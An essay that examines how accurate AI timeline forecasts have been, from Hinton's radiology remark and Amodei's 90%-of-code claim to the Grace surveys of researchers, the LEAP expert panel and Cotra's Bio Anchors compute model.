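Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", though it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists, and many in the United States struggle to hire enough.

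Hinton predicted that software would get very good at reading scans, and on some kinds of scan it did. He also predicted that the profession would therefore need no new recruits, but that depended on hospitals, regulation and everything radiologists do besides looking at images. A student who took his advice would have given up a well-paid career. In 2025, Hinton said the remark had been too broad and was meant to cover only image analysis.

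Shane Legg of DeepMind has kept to one date for longer than almost anyone. In a 2011 interview, Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, and was still giving 50% by 2028 in 2023. The 2028 forecast remains open, and its outcome will be weaker evidence of Legg's accuracy than people expect, because a 50% forecast gets the same Brier score whether or not the event happens. Legg deserves credit mainly for treating 2028 as realistic when most of the field did not, but only if AGI arrives near that date.

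Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, has predicted earlier dates. In 2020 he expected AI to be vastly smarter than people in under five years. In March 2024 he said it would "probably" be smarter than any single human the following year, and a month later he said within two years. In January 2026 he said this might happen by the end of that year, and in 2027 at the latest. The 2025 dates passed without a system that most people would describe that way.

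Predicting "next year" every year scores badly, even though the prediction eventually comes true. If a forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving in the next year, six years running, and it arrives in the sixth, the average Brier score (where lower is better) is (5 × 0.49 + 0.09)/6, or about 0.42. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council on Foreign Relations that he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). Amodei said programmers would still have to decide what the software should do, how to design it and whether the design was secure.

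Amodei's prediction has a number and a deadline, as a good forecast should, but he didn't say whose code he meant. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took it to mean all the code that anyone produces, which is the natural reading. On that reading, the prediction had clearly failed by September. When The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to grade the prediction, Claude gave it an F.

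Amodei disagreed, and told the software executive Marc Benioff that autumn that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several of its customers. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it did "on many teams", but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written about seven months after the original prediction, put the share closer to 50%, counting only lines that staff had merged into a shared code base. If one-off scripts also count, the share was probably closer to 90%.

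| Whose code, and which code | Was it 90% AI-written by autumn 2025? |
|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | No |
| Merged code at Anthropic | No, about half |
| Merged code on some teams at Anthropic | Yes |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Possibly |

Redwood Research judged the prediction false but not absurd. On the charitable reading, which covers only Anthropic, Redwood took Amodei to be giving about a 65% chance of success within six months, and estimated that success would actually take nine to fifteen months. It also estimated that a sceptic would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, meaning that the sceptic would have given a little over twice as much probability to what actually happened.

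Six months later, *Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, said it might well be true that AI was generating 90% of new lines of code, and that the real share was probably higher. The blogger had saved the quotation for a year, expecting to laugh at it.

Amodei was right about the direction but too early by perhaps a factor of two or three, a smaller error than Simon's factor of four on chess. It is more worrying that he seems to have been wrong about the present. Access to evidence helps only if the speaker has looked at it, and although Anthropic can count its own code, its chief executive gave a figure that Redwood Research thinks was far too high for the company as a whole.

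Amodei made a bigger forecast in the same conversation, and it was better because it included a probability. He was 70% or 80% confident that in two to four years, between March 2027 and March 2029, models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields and able to do any job that people do remotely.

### When the forecaster can make it happen

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said "we think it is plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He described these goals as the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements".

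OpenAI defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Most of the evidence it published was about usage. By mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by OpenAI's research staff, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI also reported that, over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed a human to step in at least once, so whether the agents qualify as interns depends on what one expects of an intern.

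Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. This matters even if the company did not cheat, because its prediction was a target it could influence rather than a forecast of an outside event, such as an eclipse. A mayor who promises a bridge by September can similarly hire more crews, open it with one lane, or decide that a footbridge is enough.

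When a company meets its target, outsiders learn that it can deliver what it concentrates on, but they learn much less about whether its leaders can foresee developments they don't control, such as what rivals will build or how fast businesses will adopt AI. A missed target is just as hard to interpret, because the company may have changed its priorities.

Targets still carry some information. Executives seldom announce a deadline their engineers consider hopeless, so an outsider who heard Altman's target in 2025 had some reason to expect capable research agents within a year. But people tend to be worse at estimating how long their own projects will take than at estimating other people's. A target can test foresight only if its definition and measurements are fixed in advance and an outsider grades the result.

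Amodei's 90% prediction falls somewhere between the two. No company could make it come true for all the world's programmers, but Anthropic could raise the share of its own code that AI writes by getting staff to use Claude as much as possible. Redwood Research notes that this would raise the percentage without making engineers much more productive, partly because AI makes it easy to write code of very little value.

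### Predictions that AI would not manage it

Practitioners have also been too pessimistic, including about their own specialities. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the world's strongest Go programs, guessed that a program would beat a top professional without a handicap in about ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016.

Yann LeCun argued in a January 2022 interview that no model trained only on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots were correctly answering what happens to the object. This counts against the example LeCun chose, but one correct answer doesn't prove that a model understands physics, which was his real subject.

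The economist Bryan Caplan, who is not an AI practitioner, gave ChatGPT a D on an economics exam in January 2023 and then bet that no AI would be getting A's on such exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A about two months later. Caplan then tested it on a new exam, in case the old one had been in its training data, and it got an A again.

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, were among the very few people in this history who gave probabilities. In early 2022, Christiano gave an AI system at most an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Both men had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability, so his forecast scored one bit better on a logarithmic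 scale.

| Prediction | Time given | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is chess champion | 10 years | 40 years |
| Coulom, 2014: a program beats a top Go professional | About 10 years | Under 2 years |
| Hinton, 2016: deep learning does better than radiologists | 5 years, perhaps 10 | Still not the whole job after 10 |
| Caplan, 2023: AI gets A's in economics | More than 6 years | About 2 months to the first A |
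| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of the code | 3 to 6 months | Perhaps 9 to 15 months, at Anthropic |

Some sceptical predictions held up. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he collected in 1978. He finally lost to a machine in 1989. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no program could play even amateur chess, and he lost to one two years later. He gets blamed for a failed prediction, but he may not have been making one, as he always maintained that the sentence described the programs of 1965.

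### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) is the best-known attempt to go beyond anecdotes. It draws on 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if the source gave a range, and the year with a 50% probability if the source gave one. He had to use his judgment for vague phrases such as "during this century".

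The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more. Many predictions placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 that they attributed to non-experts. A date about twenty years away is close enough to make the predictor's work sound important, but is unlikely to be checked before they retire. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support it, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

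The most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts gave nearly the same answers, came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports that the published data had no column identifying experts. It had a column for how each person had reached their date, and one option was "expert authority", meaning roughly that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained intuition. The study had apparently used this label to identify the experts. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and several others appeared in both groups, and the AI researcher Marcus Hutter counted as a non-expert while the journalist behind the disputed *Life* article counted as an expert.

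Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of work each predictor did, which produced small groups with different results. Of the predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that the broader case against expert timelines still held, because the experts contradicted one another and many of their predicted dates had already passed.

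Another of the study's comparisons is weaker than it looks. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and their time spans resembled those of the rest, which Armstrong and Sotala took as a bad sign for the remaining predictions. But a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had come, so the failures were bound to have fairly short time spans. A 1990 prediction that AI was 50 years away could not be among them, however bad the reasoning behind it.

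AI Impacts later removed duplicates and other doubtful entries and added some that were missing, leaving 65 predictions. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a median date of 2030 by Armstrong's method, the same as before the changes. That median is now close to many current forecasts. This doesn't make it right, but 2030 hasn't arrived, so it is too early to dismiss the prediction, even though people cited this collection for years as proof that AI predictions are worthless.

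The cleaned data also give a rough idea of how biased public predictions are toward early dates. People who expect AI soon have more reason to write a book about it, and publishers have more reason to print it. Collectors add to this bias when they record "AI by 2029" as a prediction but leave out "no AI by 2029". The original collection included only Kurzweil's side of a bet in which he said that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor said that none would.

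AI Impacts measured the effect by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people, who answer because they are asked. The surveys gave later dates in about half of the comparisons and roughly the same dates in the others. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that this bias makes the median prediction earlier by less than a decade. A larger bias arises because people who expect quick progress are more likely to join the field and become experts. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates this selection bias at around two decades.

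These estimates are rough and can't simply be added to a forecast made today. The typical prediction in the collection was about 30 years out, so a bias of under ten years was at most about a third of the forecast's length. For a three-year forecast, the same proportion would be one year.

### Two forecasters who graded themselves

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT and before he joined OpenAI. It is a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. Kokotajlo imagined chatbots that were fun to talk to but that intellectuals found shallow, training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and AI assistants in wide use by 2026. He also predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, trained in 2023. Kokotajlo and his co-authors on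 a later scenario, AI 2027, say the story also predicted the rise of models that reason step by step and American controls on chip exports.

In the story, Kokotajlo underestimated some developments and overestimated others. He expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero already ranked in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to have split the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026, but it has split much less than that.

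Kokotajlo's story is impressive on the whole, but it is hard to score because it gives no probabilities and each reader decides which sentences count as predictions. A grader who counts every technical detail will rate it higher than one who gives the politics equal weight.

The State of AI Report, which the investor Nathan Benaich and colleagues publish every year, is easier to grade because each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the team marks them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the team counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, which is 48% correct, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. In the editions up to 2024, predictions about industry did best, at 75% with half credit, while those about investment scored only 38%.

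Benaich's team explains every verdict in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), and the explanations show that some verdicts were lenient. One prediction required an image-recognition model to match a record accuracy of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The team counted it as a hit when a model reached 89.53% with about a fifth. Another prediction was that an AI-generated song would enter the American top ten or Spotify's top hits of 2024. The team counted that as a hit too, citing one song released before the prediction and another that reached number 27 in Germany. A third prediction was that a large AI company would acquire a chip company, which the team later widened to "acquires or builds". Counting all three as misses would lower the strict score to 43%.

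Even a fair score would be hard to interpret, because the team attaches no probabilities and nobody knows how difficult the questions were. The team says that most of its predictions are of unlikely events, which would make a 48% hit rate very good. But several predicted that little would change. The team predicted that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, that self-driving cars would mostly stay in testing, that global AI rules would make little progress, and that no competitor would reduce Nvidia's lead. All four predictions were correct, but a forecast of no change would also have got them right.

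The misses are more informative. By the team's account, its predictions were wrong about timing more often than about direction. The 2021 edition predicted that Anthropic would establish itself as a third major force in AGI research within a year, and the team marked the prediction a miss in 2022 with the words "Not yet."

One of the predictions for 2027 reads, in full, "AGI 2027." Somebody will have to grade that.

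### How a prediction gets onto a list

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 failed predictions by 30 people, six of them by Musk. Only two were too pessimistic. Because the list includes only failures, it doesn't show how often these people were right or whether their predictions were usually too optimistic. It also counts reasonable forecasts as failures. One entry is the early end of Legg's range, which Legg had called possible rather than likely. If Legg had given it a 10% probability, its Brier score would be 0.01, where 0 is perfect.

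Selecting people whose forecasts were right gives the opposite impression. *The AI people have been right a lot* describes a small community that took advanced AI seriously in 2015, when Matthews, then a journalist, dismissed it. Two of its members, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, made very accurate forecasts for 2025, except that AI companies earned far more than they expected. Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews puts the likely total at $650 billion to $700 billion. These are real successes, and the errors were underestimates. But Matthews went looking for people who had been right, and he now works for a funder from the same community. He also mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of enthusiasts for the future, whose record was much worse.

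Fame also affects which predictions are remembered. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, about 27% expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% expected it to take more than 50. The second group was right, but few people remember them. Simon and Minsky are routinely listed because they were eminent, quotable and wrong. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in one widely used collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom a single interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Many of them had read one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters.

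Until AGI arrives, each predicted date that passes will prove those who said "not yet" right, even if AGI is only a day away. The failures of 1967 and 1985 are therefore almost no evidence about whether 2028 is too early. They do show that being one of the best-informed people in the world did not justify Simon's confidence, and readers can fairly doubt anyone who now sounds as sure without better reasons.

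On narrower questions, practitioners' predictions have been both too early and too late, and the recent ones are often off by months or a few years. These cases can't be used to calculate a success rate for practitioners, because nobody recorded all their predictions as they made them. They also don't show whether practitioners predicted better than outsiders, who mostly weren't answering the same questions. Surveys partly avoid these problems because everyone in a group answers the same question, including people who expect nothing soon and would never have written an essay about it.

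## Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the best-known surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, which was sent in May 2016 to 1,634 people who had published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these, 352 (21%) replied. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) covers a rerun six years later, which got 738 replies from about 4,271 researchers contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third survey, from October 2023, which included authors from six publication venues, offered each a $50 reward and got 2,778 replies, a 15% response rate.

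These people are practitioners, but few are insiders. In 2016, 82% worked in academia.

The main question hardly changed between surveys. It asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to think about what is feasible rather than what businesses adopt. This is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI, because "every task" includes surgery and house wiring. (Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), but they changed the definition, so their dates don't belong in the same series.)

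### How thousands of answers become one date

Half of the respondents give the years by which they think the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half give the probability that it will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace's team fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers to get that person's probability that the milestone will have happened by any given year. The team then averages these probabilities across respondents for each year. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

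The date at which the average forecast reaches 50% may not match any one researcher's opinion. Suppose three researchers give machines a 95%, 45% and 10% chance of outperforming people at everything by 2047. The average is 50%, so 2047 becomes the group's date, although none of the three gave a 50% chance and two were far from it.

| Survey | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
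|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 50% date for "every task" moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then became thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the latter two. The 2023 survey's wider sample doesn't seem to explain the drop, since Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences had much the same opinions as the other respondents.

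But the same researchers' forecasts for narrower abilities barely changed. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 specific tasks, and their dates moved earlier by only one year on average. Eleven moved later. Part of the contrast arises because a date eight years away has less room to move earlier than one 38 years away. Still, a reader would not have guessed from the task forecasts alone that the researchers' date for machines outperforming humans at every task had moved thirteen years earlier.

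### The same sample, decades apart

People should give consistent answers whether they are asked for a year or a probability. Someone who thinks there is an even chance by 2040 should answer 50% when asked about 2040. But in a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who named years put the even-odds date 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace's team had randomly assigned respondents to the two versions of the question, so the groups should have held similar views. The published date of 2047 gives the versions equal weight. Using only one would have produced a date of 2040 or 2057, and Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate.

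The table shows a larger gap between the dates for tasks and occupations. Some respondents were asked when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. In the 2023 survey, the date for occupations was 2116, 69 years after the date for tasks. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. These answers seem inconsistent, because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should already be better at every occupation.

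Grace's team can't fully explain this. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without disruption. The question about occupations came after several others on particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thinking about these may have made automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have pictured businesses actually replacing their staff, although the question told them not to.

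The 2016 answers about the job of an AI researcher suggest that many respondents had no settled view. Those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to beat people at every task in 30 years, but didn't expect machines to be able to do an AI researcher's job for 109 years. In 2023, when Grace's team asked which existing occupation would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often chose one in computing and mathematics.

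### Scoring the milestones

It is too early to check the predicted dates for "every task", but some of the predictions for narrower milestones can be checked. In June 2023, Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 and 2022 answers with what had happened, using the year in which respondents gave success a 50% chance.

| Milestone | 2016 answer | 2022 answer | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
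| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |

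The experts' 2016 predictions look well calibrated. By Alexander's count, six milestones arrived earlier than predicted and six later, as unbiased forecasters should expect. Only the milestone for the video game Angry Birds fell outside the experts' 90% range.

The 2022 respondents, however, predicted later dates for all nine milestones that had been reached by the time Alexander wrote. Eight of these were reached before the dates by which respondents had given them even a 10% chance. Some had been reached before the survey began. For example, a program called Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but the researchers surveyed in 2022 predicted that this would take until 2027.

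That could be a trick question, since people don't expect a survey about the future to include the past. Alexander found a fairer test in ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the 2022 survey closed. His judges decided that it met five more milestones that the researchers had said would take between four and ten years.

Alexander's explanation is that respondents were choosing a number of years ahead rather than a calendar year. A researcher who always answers "seven years" for a problem that sounds hard but not hopeless would predict 2023 when asked in 2016 and 2029 when asked in 2022. If AI solves the problem in 2023, the first prediction is exactly right and the second is six years too late. Over the six years between surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later, which is halfway between no change, as expected if respondents had a fixed date in mind, and the six-year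 shift expected if they always gave the same number of years. The same habit may explain the cluster of older predictions that Armstrong and Sotala found at 16 to 25 years ahead.

There are other reasons to discount the 2016 success. Alexander credits the essay prediction, the survey's most impressive hit, to a panel of 352 experts, but each expert saw only a few milestones, and Grace and colleagues received 42 answers about essays. The prediction was exact because Alexander used only the answers of people who named a year. The published date, which averages both versions of the question, was 2026, three years off.

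By the end of 2026, the largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. The 2016 respondents thought AI would need about 34 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard undergraduate contest, and 43 years to routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals. The 2023 respondents put the second figure at 22 years and gave 27 years for solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem.

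AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which makes 2050 look very late for the Putnam. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revisits a January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. AI had proved so many theorems by the summer that the forecaster counted the prediction as a miss, then decided on a closer look that the case was more ambiguous. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, followed in November 2026 with the help of AI, taking three years instead of 27. But the survey's milestone requires AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans", so a grader would need to know how much people contributed.

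The researchers were also poor at putting the milestones in order. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon the 2022 respondents expected AI to reach each one and how soon it did. The 2016 forecasts fit this pattern. Researchers then expected AI to master Angry Birds in three years and laundry in under six. Neither had happened by mid-2023, while the mathematics they had expected to take decades was arriving within ten years. Errors in the order matter more than errors in the dates because shifting every date by the same amount can't correct them.

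### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Grace's team mostly surveys new people each time. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute instead set up a standing panel that answers new questions every month, many with deadlines only a year or two away. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel, known as LEAP, has 339 experts. LEAP also includes superforecasters and members of the public.

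LEAP's experts differ from Grace's. The 277 who took part in *Wave 2* (2025) included 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. *Wave 2* also asked whether AI would solve "or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts there whether or not it meets Grace's stricter test.

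Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth survey wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

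Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Panelists then gave a year, assuming this would happen. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047.

People tend to quote the year without the assumption, which makes AGI sound closer than the experts think it is. A forecaster who held the median expert's views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance would reach 50% in the year when the conditional chance is 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which is about halfway between 2050 and 2065. The unconditional median is therefore around 2057. This is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

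In Grace's 2023 survey, AI researchers gave 2047 as the date when machines would outperform everyone at every task, including physical work, at a lower cost. Three years later, after rapid progress, LEAP's experts gave a later date, even though the system they were asked about could ignore physical work, fail at a tenth of the tasks and cost five times as much as a person. Some of the difference comes from who answered, and some from LEAP's requirements that the system be on sale and that a majority of the panel recognise it, so the two figures are not evidence of a trend.

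In the same wave, experts and superforecasters predicted METR's time horizon, measured here as the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, so most of the increase that both groups expected by the end of the year had already happened.

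The panel's longer forecast looks even more cautious. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, which the experts expected within eight months or so. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes another 1.2 doublings, but the median expert didn't expect this until 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. Either the experts expected progress to slow at the start of 2027 to about a quarter of its earlier speed or, as seems more likely, they didn't check their two answers against each other.

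The 3.4-hour forecast was almost certainly too low, although the exact error is hard to state because the newer models are too capable for the test to measure precisely. In June, METR (2026) ran the next model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged the model roughly on trend, and better overall than an early version of the preview that had scored 3 hours 6 minutes. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research had become harder to measure as they grew.

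### A percentage that wasn't a probability

LEAP's most criticised question concerned the state of AI at the end of 2030. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and panelists predicted what share of the panel would choose each one as the closest match at that point. In the rapid scenario, AI outdoes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. On average, panelists predicted that 23% of the panel would choose this scenario. The institute announced this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

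But an expected share of the vote differs from a probability of winning. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, a panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate could still expect a quarter of their colleagues to call it rapid, and so answer "25%" for a scenario they think has no chance of happening. Critics pointed this out, including titotal, the physicist who criticised the AI 2027 forecast. In December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement in which many people had first seen the number. Titotal published a full analysis of the error soon afterwards. In the corrected wording, the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

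Critics also objected that the slow scenario wasn't slow. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours and write songs as good as a major record label's, and panelists had no lower option. A member of the research team replied that panelists only had to pick the closest match, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The objection has since weakened, because METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a 50% success rate on software tasks of about twelve hours. METR's tasks are not freelance jobs, but the programming part of the scenario no longer looks ambitious for 2030. The general worry is still valid, because panelists can infer what the survey's designers consider normal when the lowest option is called "slow".

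### What the answers measure

In the surveys Grace's team ran in 2016 and 2023, researchers' forecasts varied with where they had gone to university but not with their experience, whether measured by citations or years in the field. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in North America expected machines to surpass people at every task in 74 years, compared with 30 years for those from Asia. In 2023, respondents from Asia still gave dates 11 years earlier than the rest. If the forecasts came from knowledge of AI, one would expect them to vary with experience, and where someone studied seems to have little bearing on the future of machine learning. The dates therefore probably reflect general attitudes to technology as well as expertise.

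A survey date is therefore best seen as a measure of how close a group feels AI is when asked in a particular way. That feeling contains some information, but the wording of the question can easily affect the date more. The well-known 13-year drop is smaller than the 17-year gap between asking for a year and asking for a probability, and much smaller than the 69-year gap between asking about tasks and asking about jobs.

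Changes in the answers are more trustworthy than the dates, provided the wording stays the same. Even the more cautious version of Grace's question produced an estimate of 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years from both versions combined in 2022. So researchers did come to expect AI sooner, even if the 2047 estimate is unreliable. Grace's surveys can't show how far individuals changed their minds, because only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016.

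In 2025, and again nine months later in 2026, the institute asked its LEAP panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer. Another 15% moved up by more than a point, and 11% moved down by more than a point despite fast progress in AI between the surveys.

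## Models based on computing power

Ajeya Cotra explained the reasoning behind her Bio Anchors model in more than 200 pages, whereas a survey answer such as "2047" comes with no explanation. She circulated a draft in 2020, while working at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, and the model became the landmark timeline forecast of the early 2020s. Nobody can check the date it forecasts yet, but researchers can now compare its inputs with several years of measurements.

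Cotra asked when a developer could afford the computation to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution. According to a summary by Epoch AI, she split this into how much computation such a model would take with 2020 methods and when anyone could pay for that much. In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and asked people not to share the graphs widely.

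### What brains suggest about the requirement

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. Cotra took the human brain as the only existing example of general intelligence and estimated how much computation it took to produce a brain. The estimate depends on whether one counts only the learning in a person's lifetime or also the evolution that came before it.

Counting from a person's birth to age 32 gives about 10²⁷ operations. Cotra thought this too low, because engineers' devices are seldom as efficient as nature's and because the estimate implied a good chance that a model on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, was already transformative. She raised the estimate to 10²⁸ and gave it little weight.

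Counting from the first neurons gives a far larger number. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as fast as a nematode, a tiny worm. The total is about 10⁴¹ operations, roughly 10¹⁷ times as many as Google used to train its large PaLM model in 2022.

For her other estimates, Cotra assumed that the model does as much computation per second of experience as a brain, and estimated how much experience it needs. This depends mostly on the "effective horizon length" (different from METR's time horizon), which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. The horizon might be the time it takes to read a sentence if the task is to answer a true-or-false question about it, but it could be years if the task is to learn to run a company. Cotra considered the horizon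 length her largest source of uncertainty and used three ranges for it.

| Basis of the estimate | Median operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
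| Brain-sized network, horizon from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every one of these estimates is far too low. The weights are Cotra's own judgment.

### From a requirement to a date

The second question looks easier because it rests on measurable trends. Cotra expected a rapid rise in spending until 2025. After that, she assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, a share she based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She also expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that varied with the estimate.

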